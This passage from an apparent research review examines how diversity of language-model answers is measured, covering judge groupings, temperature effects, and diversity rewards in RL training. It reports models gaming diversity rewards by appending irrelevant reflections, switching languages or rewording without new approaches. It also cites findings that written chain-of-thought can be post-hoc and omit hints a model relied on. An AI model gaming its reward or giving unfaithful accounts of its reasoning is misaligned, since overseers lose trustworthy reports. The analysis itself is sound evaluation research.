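
Using the judge's groupings, Lee and colleagues tested the automatic scores on far more solutions than people had labelled. They built two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, with one set covering one more approach than the other, and checked whether each score ranked the set with more approaches higher. Guessing would be right half the time. They did this 500 times per problem, for 57 to 178 problems depending on the model and difficulty tier.

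The table shows how the four solutions divide among approaches. The last column gives the average distance under a perfect measure that returns 1 for two solutions with different approaches and 0 otherwise.

| Tier | Less diverse set | More diverse set | Perfect average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four the same | two and two | 0 against 0.67 |
| 2 | two and two | two, one and one | 0.67 against 0.83 |
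| 3 | two, one and one | all four different | 0.83 against 1 |

They tested bigram distance, self-BLEU, cosine distance, reasoning path divergence and the share of unique equations in a set. All five did fairly well in Tier 1 and much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. The same happened with sets of six solutions, with four other encoders and with problems from OlympiadBench.

Lee and colleagues conclude that these scores detect coarse contrasts but not finer ones. That is fair, but the gap a score has to detect is four times as large in Tier 1 as in the other tiers. Any noisy average over pairs would therefore do worse in the other tiers, even if it tracked approaches, and this accounts for some of the decline.

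A further test avoids this problem by comparing single pairs of solutions, one with the same approach and one with different approaches. The scores did about as well as in Tier 1. Cosine distance was the weakest for all three models that wrote the solutions, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. Reasoning path divergence, which involves summarising and matching, did not beat bigram distance. These scores contain some information about approach, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't show that a model has added a third method to its usual two.

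### Judges with different thresholds

Other researchers use different criteria for what counts as a distinct approach. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tell their judge to separate two solutions that share a general approach if they differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes a judge that reads 32 solutions at once and rates their diversity from 0 to 10 on three scales. One of these scales includes differences in the order of steps, which Lee and colleagues' prompt explicitly excludes.

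The triangle solutions would probably form three groups under Rahman and colleagues' rule, but they could form one under a strict reading of the merge rule. Neither count is wrong, but if a paper reports "three approaches" without printing its prompt, readers can't interpret the number.

### Models compared with human solvers

Starting from methods that people have used can make the threshold less arbitrary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 80 problems from American mathematics competitions and collected the solutions that members of Art of Problem Solving, an online community, had posted. They sorted these into 217 strategies, separating two solutions only if the decisive step was different. Two people independently coded 30 of the problems and agreed on 93% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.865.

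They then asked four leading models of early 2026 to solve each problem in several distinct ways. When asked for just one solution, the models had been right on 95% to 100% of the problems.

| | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |
| All four together | 225 | 81% |

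Every model found fewer strategies than the human collection contains, which Yang and colleagues present as a gap between accuracy and flexibility. But the human collection pools the work of many people, while each model had one attempt. The four models together found 175 of the 217 human strategies and 50 valid ones that were not in the collection, so their total of 225 was slightly higher than the human total. On a subset of 20 problems, two further runs raised the models' combined total from 144 to 177, but even after three runs the best model had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

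Together, the four models found 72% of the human strategies in geometry, their weakest subject, compared with 97% in algebra. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible reason. It finds that human solutions rely more on constructions, symmetry and relations between angles, while models tend to use equations and coordinates, and that this difference is largest in geometry.

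Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, matched the models' solutions to the strategies. They chose the same strategy for 85.4% of 924 solutions (kappa = 0.805), and people settled the disagreements. People also reviewed 261 solutions on which the AI coders had agreed, and confirmed their choice for 84.7%. Agreement between AI coders is worth reporting, but it doesn't replace having people check their choices.

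The study measures how much variety a model can produce on request, whereas a response set shows what the model produces when asked the same question repeatedly. A model that can list four strategies when asked may still use the same strategy in ten separate answers.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All these methods compare what a model wrote, and the written steps may not be how it reached its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model has written any reasoning. The paper calls reasoning *post-hoc* if the answer was already fixed when the model began writing.

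*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews similar evidence that when a bias in the prompt influences a model's answer, the model gives reasons that don't mention the bias. In one study it cites, reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The paper itself argues that the role of the written steps depends on task difficulty, so findings from easy questions may not apply to hard ones.

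Different arguments for the same answer are useful to someone who wants several proofs to read or check, regardless of how the model produced them. But ten different arguments may not be ten independent confirmations, because the model may have settled on the answer first and then written all ten to justify it.

Rahman and colleagues propose a partial remedy called *faithful diversity*. They train small models on a handful of problems and examine 16 responses per problem at various points in training. OpenAI's o3 labels each response 1 if its reasoning supports its final answer, ½ if the support has serious gaps, and 0 if there is no real support. It judges only whether the reasoning leads to the answer, not whether the answer is right. GPT-4o sorts responses into groups by approach, and the diversity score is

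diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of groups and H is the entropy of their shares. The score is 0 if there is only one group. Faithful diversity is the same score calculated only from responses labelled 1.

The filter changed the ranking of the models. On the mathematics problems, a Llama model had higher diversity than the Qwen models but did worse on new problems. Much of Llama's variety had come from responses that gave the correct answer with reasoning that didn't support it. Once Rahman and colleagues removed those responses, its lead in diversity disappeared.

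Rahman and colleagues take a high score to mean a wide range of reasoning paths, but the formula as printed measures how evenly the responses are spread across approaches. Sixteen responses score 1 whether they split evenly between two approaches or each take a different one. If one response in the two-way split switches to a third approach, making the groups eight, seven and one, the score falls to 0.71. The number of approaches should appear beside any such score.

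There is also reason to be cautious about the faithfulness labels. The researchers compared o3's labels with those of two other models and found kappas of 0.752 and 0.649. These figures measure agreement on whether the reasoning supports the answer, not on which responses share an approach. They also come from only 16 outputs of one model at three stages of training. A small human check found what the researchers call fair alignment.

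"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in research on post-hoc reasoning. The filter removes a lucky guess followed by irrelevant algebra, but it keeps a sound argument written after the model's answer was already determined, because nothing in the text would show this.

### From mathematics to open questions

Lee and colleagues limit their claims to mathematics with definite answers and to small and medium-sized models. The two causes of error they identify should be at least as common elsewhere, because ten answers to a policy question will restate the question and give the same background, and everyday language allows more rewording than algebra does. Their judge's 85% accuracy is much less likely to carry over, since annotators agreed far less on geometry than on algebra.

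On an open question, the conclusion varies as well as the reasoning, so a researcher who wants to compare the reasoning has to select answers that share a conclusion. *Argument Collapse* (2026) does this with essays on public debates. It compares only essays that make the same main argument and counts their distinct supporting arguments. Essays by language models had fewer unique supporting arguments than essays by people. Asking a model to write as different people raised its rate of unique supporting arguments to 18.4% on average, still well below the human rate. The models also tended to appeal to general principles where people named a specific case.

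Judge models are harder to validate on such material. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three judge models rated how comprehensive a model's reasoning was on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judge models agreed with each other moderately (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the people hardly agreed (0.09). Each judge model's correlation with the average human rating was between 0.16 and 0.33. Ratings on which people agree so little can't correlate strongly with anything, so these low correlations reflect the task as much as the judge models. Still, judge models can agree with each other without measuring what people would.

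Grouping also assumes that each answer has one approach, but an answer to an open question can have several. A judge could easily separate the two sentences in DIFFERENT REASONS. But among longer answers, one might favour closing the street because of injuries and trade, another because of trade and air quality, and a third because of all three. Putting each answer in exactly one group would either hide some of the differences or ignore some of the overlap. Listing the reasons in each answer and comparing the lists would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to decide when two reasons are the same.

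## How sampling temperature raises the scores

Sampling at a higher temperature can raise most diversity scores without any change to the model or the question. Temperature rescales the logits after the model computes them, so it doesn't change what the model has learned about the question.

### One token at three temperatures

Suppose someone asks a model for a one-token answer to whether the city should close the street to cars. At a temperature of T = 1, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.80, "no" with 0.15 and "unsure" with 0.05. Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, which are 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224. They add up to 1.505, so the probability of "yes" falls to 0.894/1.505, or 0.59.

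| Temperature | "yes" | "no" | "unsure" | Entropy | Chance that ten answers include "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 80% |

The entropy, measured in *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), rises more than fivefold from the first row to the last, although the three answers and their order of probability stay the same. It approaches 0 at very low temperatures and ln 3, about 1.10, at very high ones, so a researcher could get any value in between by choosing the temperature.

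A second model might give these answers probabilities of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 at T = 1. Its entropy would be 0.94, the same as the first model's at T = 2. The first model much more strongly favours closing the street, but you can't tell that from the two scores.

### How the effect builds up over a long answer

A long answer involves hundreds of such choices, mostly about wording, such as whether to write "street" or "road". Suppose each choice has the three probabilities above. At T = 0.5, two answers then have a 47% chance of being identical after ten choices. That chance falls to 1.7% at T = 1 and 0.03% at T = 2. Diversity scores based on word overlap therefore rise quickly with temperature, even if every answer recommends the same thing.

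High temperatures also make nonsense more likely. A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, and at most points in a sentence nearly all of them would be absurd. Suppose that one token fits, with a probability of 0.999, and that 100,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.001 equally. At T = 1.2, the unsuitable tokens together have a probability of 2.1%. At T = 2 they have 91%, because this temperature takes the square root of each probability before rescaling them to sum to 1, and the square root of a tiny number is much larger than the number. Over fifty tokens, the chance of at least one unsuitable token is 5% at T = 1, 66% at T = 1.2 and almost 100% at T = 2. Real models don't spread the remainder equally, so the temperature at which they break down varies. Once an absurd token is in the text, the model continues from it, so more absurd tokens become likely.

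Many systems limit this damage with *top-p sampling*. They keep tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p, and discard the rest.

Incoherent answers also raise semantic entropy, because a garbled answer seldom entails another and so seldom shares a group with one. If seven of ten answers recommend closing the street and three are gibberish, each of the three will probably form its own group. The entropy is then 0.94, even though all the readable answers agree. If all ten are gibberish, the entropy approaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30.

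To check how well the grouping works on such text, Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 of the entailment model's judgments on answers to CoQA questions, sampled at T = 1.5. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the accompanying passage. The entailment model judged correctly whether two answers were equivalent only 61% of the time, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. This figure doesn't separate answers wrongly split from answers wrongly merged, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes raised or lowered the entropy.

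They also found that semantic entropy best predicts wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5 on both CoQA and TriviaQA. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate. At high temperatures on CoQA, semantic entropy, which merges answers with the same meaning, predicted errors less well than length-adjusted entropy without merging.

A temperature of 0.5 may not suit other models. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT models from 2022, and newer ones may stay coherent at higher temperatures. Also, 0.5 is the best temperature for detecting errors, not for measuring diversity. Someone who wants to know how often a deployed model recommends closing the street should sample at the temperature its users get.

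### The decoding test

Before running their content test, Tevet and Berant ran a *decoding test* to see how closely each diversity score follows temperature. They generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, for the same three tasks as the content test. They then computed the Spearman correlation between temperature and each score. This correlation is 1 if the score always rises with temperature. The human ratings are averages over ten raters per set.

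| | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-BERT, cosine distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Distinct-n followed temperature most closely on all three tasks but did poorly in the content test, where people did best. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of the responses. They call this a hint when they discuss the results, but in their abstract they present it as demonstrated.

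The hint is reasonable, but there are other explanations for the gap. Distinct-n is an exact count, while human ratings vary between people, and noise in a measure lowers its correlation with anything else. Tevet and Berant also found in pilot experiments that people rate low-quality sets as less diverse. They told the raters to ignore quality, but if the raters didn't fully do so, the lower quality of text sampled at high temperatures would make the ratings rise less, even if the content was becoming more varied.

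The choice of correlation also matters. Tevet and Berant report a second word-overlap score for dialogue replies, based on the cosine similarity of n-gram counts. Its Spearman correlation with temperature was 0.89, but the score was already high at low temperatures and had little room to rise. Its Pearson correlation with temperature, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, was 0.60, lower than the 0.77 for human ratings.

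Even human ratings of diversity have high Spearman correlations with temperature. People did see the sets become more varied as the temperature rose, but they rated diversity as a whole, so we can't tell from the correlations whether they were responding to form or content.

The models are another limitation. They were GPT-2-large, from 2019, and MASS, a model from the same period that the researchers had trained further on stories and dialogue. In their example, MASS completes a story about a man who sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At T = 0.25, four of the five endings shown are "It was a fire." At T = 0.8, two of the five are that sentence, and in another the authorities put the fire out. At T = 1.1, one ending is "It turned out to be a mechanic" and another begins "They co-worker matter how bad". The distinct-2 of the three sets rises from 0.48 to 0.74 and then to 0.82.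 Some of the first increase comes from new content, but much of the second comes from nonsense. Because MASS produces so few sensible endings, its results can't show how temperature affects a model that can produce many.

### What later studies measured

More recent studies seem to conflict, largely because they measured different things. The most direct evidence about models' conclusions comes from *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which collects numerical ratings from language models to compare with human cultural norms. These ratings are easy to compare because they don't require interpreting prose. Raising the temperature mainly made the models depart from the requested format and add explanations or irrelevant text, while the ratings stayed largely stable. This fits Tevet and Berant's inference well.

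Two of the open-source models complicate this result. Qwen was the exception to the stability, and its effective number of rating categories rose by as much as 3.4 for one persona. The researchers couldn't complete the analysis for Phi at higher temperatures because the model stopped giving ratings. They dropped answers without a rating, so their results for Phi cover only the answers that included one.

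*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares several scores on the same model. Its main experiments use T = 0.6, but the usual setting for the model before further training is T = 1.0. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the length-corrected distinct score by 18% on average, an embedding score by 11% and an entailment-based score by only 3%. We would expect this order if temperature mostly affects wording. However, the three percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the scores have different scales and a score close to its floor or ceiling can't change by much.

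Top-p also differed between the two settings (0.7 at T = 1.0 and 0.95 at T = 0.6), and this can affect the scores more than the temperature does. In the one-token example, "yes" has a probability of 0.80 at T = 1.0. This exceeds 0.7, so top-p sampling would discard the other two answers and the entropy would be 0. At T = 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 would keep both "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, so the answers would be more varied despite the lower temperature, with an entropy of 0.22.

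Two studies of the same collection of generated texts examine wording and style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of English and Czech texts and had them continue in the same style. They scored the continuations on broad stylistic dimensions, such as how narrative a text is, and found no systematic difference between T = 0 and T = 1. Exceptions included a version of GPT-3.5 that matched human style well at T = 1 but was among the worst at T = 0. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that vocabulary was at least as varied at T = 1 as at T = 0 for every model except DeepSeek in Czech.

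These results are compatible, since a text can use a wider range of words without becoming more or less narrative. But neither study compares repeated answers to one prompt. Both describe the texts a model produces on average, and an average can stay the same while individual answers vary more. Milička and colleagues note that temperature may still affect meaning.

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy to measure the range of ideas that models consider when they solve practical problems, develop research ideas or write stories. At each step, they sampled ten possible next steps, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy. It rose with temperature across the models they tested. It also agreed better than the other scores with human judgments of which model had the broader range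 of ideas, with a kappa of 0.56 compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for the word-overlap scores.

A rise in semantic entropy could still come from extra details or from incoherence. The models' average scores were between 1.66 and 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. Eight equally common groups would give an entropy of 2.08, so in a typical case hardly any two of the ten next steps were equivalent. At that level, the score barely distinguishes eight different plans from one plan with eight different details. Tan and colleagues found that entropy was almost unrelated to how well a model completed the task, and they take this as evidence that it doesn't simply measure error. But the solutions they judged for quality followed the most probable next step each time, so their quality scores don't show whether the other sampled steps made sense.

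Embedding distance can even fall as the temperature rises. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 rounds without a set topic, at five temperatures from 0 to 2. They repeated each conversation three times and measured how far apart the repeats were at the same stage and how far each had moved from its start.

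| Change from T = 0 to T = 2 | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words used | about 36 times as many | about 21 times as many |
| Embedding distance from the start of the conversation | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 0.03 |
| Embedding distance between repeats | 0.45 to 0.02 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

Conversations generally moved furthest from their starting point at intermediate temperatures. At T = 2, the models often produced fragments in several languages mixed with code. Kong and colleagues suggest that a conversation needs some coherence to develop in a distinct direction, though they don't claim to have established this.

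The encoder may be another reason for the low distances. Each embedding covers ten rounds of conversation, and any two long stretches of random words probably have similar embeddings. The researchers checked their distances against two language models' ratings of similarity in meaning and found correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. But the texts they checked came from conversations at the standard temperature of 0.9, so the check doesn't show that the distances are meaningful for gibberish. Semantic entropy would probably be extremely high for the same gibberish, but neither the low distances nor the high entropy would measure how much the conclusions differ.

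The repeats also differed at T = 0, where there is no random sampling. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the different names they gave the agents in each conversation. A small change in the prompt can therefore add variety at a fixed temperature.

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, come closest to measuring positions on a disputed question. They gave four models articles that supported or opposed controversial COVID-19 treatments, had them answer related questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and computed how similar the answers were to the articles. Similarity was generally lowest at 0.1 and often highest at a moderate temperature. The differences were statistically significant but could be small. For the model that followed the articles most closely, embedding similarity stayed between 0.85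 and 0.864. Describing the ideology in the prompt made much more difference than changing the temperature.

This result shows how closely the answers resemble a source, but little about how much they differ from each other. Salari and colleagues joined all the answers for each ideological position into one document before comparing it with the articles, which would have averaged out any split between opposing answers. Cosine similarity also can't distinguish agreeing with an article from using its vocabulary, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings may need human evaluation.

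Together, these studies support a narrower claim than Tevet and Berant's. Higher temperatures usually make wording more varied, but the one study that recorded conclusions directly found that most of them changed little. The rises in semantic entropy do not show how much of the added variety was substantive.

### When a higher temperature reveals a real minority view

Raising the temperature can also bring out substantive differences. In the one-token example, ten answers have a 40% chance of including "unsure" at T = 1 and an 80% chance at T = 2. The model gives "unsure" one time in twenty at T = 1, so it isn't noise. A researcher who wants a list of the positions a model might take has good reason to raise the temperature, as long as the answers still make sense.

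*Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) offers some evidence that the extra variety can be useful. An ensemble combines several outputs into one, which helps only if the outputs differ in a useful way. When the prompts contained representative examples, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 improved the ensemble's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by 14%, from 0.557 to 0.636. With randomly chosen examples, the score went from 0.596 to 0.591. Part of the 14% improvement came from a poor starting point, since the representative examples had done worse than the random ones at a temperature of 0.8. Still, rewording alone would be unlikely to improve the combined answer.

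A high temperature distorts how common each conclusion is. The share of "unsure" answers, for example, rises from 5% at T = 1 to 15% at T = 2. This is easy to reverse for one-token answers by squaring the shares and rescaling them to sum to 1, but harder for long answers because the temperature affects every token leading to the conclusion.

Taking more samples at T = 1 avoids the distortion. About 32 answers at T = 1 have the same 80% chance of including "unsure" as ten at T = 2, and the share of each answer estimates how often the model would give it at T = 1. The drawback is that this requires about three times as many answers. A compromise is to sample at T = 2 to find possible conclusions and at T = 1 to count how often each appears.

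### Comparing models fairly

The simplest fair comparison uses the same temperature, top-p and number of answers for both models. If these are the settings people use in practice, the comparison shows which model gives them more varied answers. This comparison isn't always possible, because some reasoning models only allow their default temperature.

Comparing two models' diversity scores at the same temperature doesn't show which model can produce more varied answers. If one model's logits are exactly twice as large as another's, the first at T = 2 has the same output distribution as the second at T = 1. The second would look more diverse if both were compared at T = 1, but raising the first model's temperature to 2 would remove the difference.

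Testing a range of temperatures helps separate the effect of temperature from the effect of the method being studied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* had models think in various languages before answering, and took 15 answers per question at six temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Mixing languages at T = 1.0 gave about as much diversity as thinking only in English at T = 2.0. Someone who had tested only those two combinations might have concluded that the language made no difference. The full set of temperatures showed that mixing languages and raising the temperature each added diversity, and that the gains could be combined.

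Diversity is easy to increase if quality is allowed to fall, however, so a sweep should record both. Tevet and Berant describe temperature and top-p as settings that trade quality against diversity. Suppose that at T = 1, 95% of model A's answers to policy questions are coherent and relevant, and ten answers contain 1.5 different recommendations on average. The figures for model B are 80% and 2.2. If raising A's temperature to 1.4 lowers its quality to 80% and increases its recommendations to 2.6, A is the more diverse model at equal quality, even though B scores higher on diversity when both are sampled at T = 1.

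The measure of quality has to suit the question. If a question has only one right answer and quality means the share of answers that are right, two models of equal quality cannot differ much in their conclusions. For open questions, it is better to check whether an answer is coherent and addresses the prompt, without judging its recommendation. A check that also judged the recommendation might remove the unusual conclusions the researcher is looking for.

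Researchers should also remove incoherent answers before computing a diversity score. In the earlier example with seven matching recommendations and three pieces of gibberish, removing the gibberish lowers the semantic entropy from 0.94 to 0. The person or model doing the filtering shouldn't know which temperature or model produced an answer, and researchers should report the number removed alongside the score. Most scores depend on the number of answers, so researchers then need to draw replacements or cut every set to the same size. If the filter removes half the answers at one setting, replacements will restore the count, but the score will describe only the coherent half of the model's output.

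## How diversity scores can be gamed by rewording and by training

A diversity score can rise while every conclusion and approach stays the same, even with the temperature fixed and incoherent answers removed, if the answers vary more in wording or anything else the score counts. A researcher who tries different prompts until the score goes up may unintentionally be selecting for rewording, and a training method that rewards a high score may have the same effect.

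### The cheapest way to raise each score

| Score | Change that leaves conclusion and approach alone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n, self-BLEU | swap in synonyms, or add unrelated text | measured |
| Embedding dispersion | add text on another topic, or change notation or format | measured for added text and notation, mostly inferred for format |
| Semantic entropy | give each answer a different extra detail | inferred from the grouping rule |
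| Judge model's count of approaches | give the same step the name of another method | inferred |

Synonyms alone can raise a diversity score based on word overlap. Eight copies of "The city should close the street to cars" contain 56 bigrams, of which 7 are different, so their distinct-2 is 0.125. Replacing "close" with "shut", "street" with "road" and "cars" with "automobiles", in every combination, gives eight versions of the same recommendation. These have 12 different bigrams out of 56, which raises distinct-2 to 0.214. The paraphrase test by Lee and colleagues showed that bigram distance and embedding distance both have this weakness when applied to real solutions.

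Adding unrelated text raises diversity scores even more effectively than rewording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a model on maths problems with a reward for 4-grams that appeared in no other solution to the same problem. The model often switched to another language or added reflections on the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer, 8, then described which parts were tough, what it had learned and how it would rate itself. If 20 of a solution's 100 4-grams are unique, its unique share is 0.20. Adding reflections that contain another 100 unique 4-grams raises that share to 120/200, or 0.60.

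Diversity scores based on embeddings have the same problem. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* reports that a model rewarded for correct answers and varied embeddings learned to answer correctly first and then add random or irrelevant content. The evidence that reformatting an answer can raise these scores is weaker, since changing the presentation added little distance in Lee and colleagues' paraphrase test.

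Adding a different harmless detail to each answer is enough to raise semantic entropy, because the answers then no longer entail each other. Some judge prompts have a similar weakness. In one that Li and colleagues tested, the judge has to decide whether the second response adds "new ideas, examples, or important details", so it could count two answers with the same conclusion as different.

A judge model that counts approaches may be influenced by how a solution labels its method. In the triangle problem, the standard formula for the length of the bisector gives CD² = 15 × 12 − 5 × 4 = 160. The formula is a special case of Stewart's theorem, so another solution could write the same line and introduce it with "by Stewart's theorem", and a judge might count that as a second approach.

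Asking for varied answers can have the same effect, because the request doesn't specify what should vary. *Multi-Novelty* (Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) adds background material to the prompt, either perspectives written by GPT-4o or descriptions of images found online. It measures the variety of the answers with self-BLEU, embedding distance and a "semantic" score that in fact compares which words the answers use. An answer that borrows from an image description can score as different on all three without changing its conclusion. A separate novelty check counts an answer as new if it adds information missing from the earlier ones, so an extra detail can be enough to pass.

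### Training with checkable answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the solutions that scored 1 more probable.

A common version is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each solution's reward with the others in its group:

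advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solutions get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

This reward does not depend on which approach a solution uses. Suppose six of the eight solutions reach the right answer with coordinates, one reaches it with a geometric argument, and one is wrong. Each correct solution has the same advantage, but training reinforces coordinates six times and the geometric argument once. Over many rounds, the common approach can displace the rare one.

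Several methods add a reward for diversity to prevent this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, propose one called DIVER, which has a text version and an equation version:

text bonus = average of (1 − BLEU) between this solution and each of the others

equation bonus = equations found only in this solution / all equations in this solution

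Hu and colleagues give the bonus only to correct solutions. When they also gave it to wrong ones, the solutions became extremely long and test accuracy fell. A length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. They also cap the bonus and reduce its weight during training.

These safeguards discourage a model from giving up correctness for variety, but a correct solution can still earn a larger bonus through rewording. Hu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, but by their own derivation, the total bonus for a finished solution is its diversity multiplied by a discount factor. Two correct solutions can therefore get different rewards because one has more unusual wording. Even if the proof held, it would show only that the bonus doesn't compromise correctness, and a model could be perfectly correct while always using the same approach.

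DQO, or Diversity Quality Optimization, is the method from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. It adds up the quality rewards of a group and then adds a multiple of

log det(K + I)

This is the log-determinant score with ε raised from 0.000001 to 1, so the reward doesn't drop sharply when two responses are nearly identical. With four responses, the term is 1.61 if they are identical and 2.77 if their embeddings are all at right angles. DQO uses a model that rates quality in place of the correctness check, even for maths, because of the irrelevant text described above.

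### Fewer approaches after training

Lee and colleagues tested whether these rewards preserve approaches. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (with about 3 and 7 billion parameters), for 100 steps on the MATH problems. They then sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones and had GPT-5.2 group them by approach. Their measure is the average number of approaches in a random selection of 16 correct solutions:

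expected approaches = Σ [1 − C(M − n, 16) / C(M, 16)], summing over all groups

Here M is the number of correct solutions, n is the size of a group and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 64 correct solutions form groups of 60, 3 and 1, a random selection of 16 always includes the largest group. It has a 58% chance of including the middle group and a 25% chance of including the smallest, so the expected number of groups included is 1.83. The measure falls when an approach becomes rare, even if some solutions still use it.

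The table gives this number for each model. The three-run column shows the mean and standard deviation over repeated training with different random seeds.

| | 3B, one run | 3B, three runs | 3B, one run, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 7B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.302 | – | 2.129 | 1.956 |
| GRPO alone | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 | 1.508 |
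| DIVER, text | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the model it started from. In the first column, DQO and the equation version of DIVER did better than plain GRPO. But over three runs, DQO's average was slightly below GRPO's, and DIVER's remaining lead of 0.046 was much smaller than the variation between runs. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, plain GRPO had the highest count of the four trained models. For the larger model, all three diversity rewards did worse than GRPO, though each result comes from one run.

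Longer training reduced the counts further. After 200 steps, the 3B model's count was 1.450 with GRPO, 1.453 with the text version of DIVER and 1.587 with DQO. DQO kept more approaches this time, but only 25.9% of its individual solutions to OlympiadBench problems were correct, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. DQO may have kept more variety partly because it improved the model less.

To keep the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems for which every version of the 3B model, including the untrained one, produced at least 16 correct solutions. The results are therefore limited to problems the base model could already solve fairly often. A trained model may also solve problems that were previously out of reach, but the count excludes any approaches it uses there. GRPO raised the 3B model's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 15.2% to 27.8%, so the excluded approaches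 could be a real gain.

### Where the extra textual diversity came from

DIVER did raise the scores it rewarded. Between steps 25 and 100, both textual diversity and equation diversity increased. To find out why, Lee and colleagues divided the solution pairs into those that share an approach and those that don't:

textual diversity = a × (average distance within an approach) + (1 − a) × (average distance between approaches)

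where a is the share of pairs with the same approach. The score can rise because same-approach pairs move apart, because different-approach pairs move apart, or because more of the pairs have different approaches. The researchers found that 80.6% of the gain came from greater distance between solutions with the same approach.

This percentage depends on how common same-approach pairs are. Suppose that 80% of pairs share an approach and every pair moves apart by 0.10. The same-approach pairs then account for 80% of the increase, although they moved no further than the others. The finding is therefore compatible with training that made all the solutions more different in wording. It fits much less well with a gain that came mostly from new approaches, since that would have changed a.

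The evidence on equations doesn't depend on this share. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of sets, each with four solutions. In one kind, all four solutions used the same approach. In the other, two solutions used one approach and two used another. Equation diversity rose sharply in the single-approach sets but changed little in the mixed ones. The model had learned to write the same approach with a wider range of equations.

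### Rewarding the judge's verdict

If word overlap and embeddings are poor rewards, an alternative is to reward what a judge model counts as a new approach. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3B model. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to use during training, so they used a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the *in-loop judge*, which groups the correct solutions and supplies the reward. They kept GPT-5.2 as a *held-out judge*, which measures the result but has no part in the reward.

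Each correct solution received a bonus that depended on n, the number of solutions in its group. In one version the bonus was 1/√n, so the total for eight solutions would be 2.83 if they were all in one group, 4 if they were in two groups of four, and 8 if each was in its own group. In another version the bonus was 1/n, which makes the total equal to the number of groups. The third version used a smoothed form of 1/√n that penalises large groups less.

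| | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) | In-loop judge (Qwen3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO alone | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| 1/√n bonus | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| 1/n bonus | 1.492 | 1.708 |

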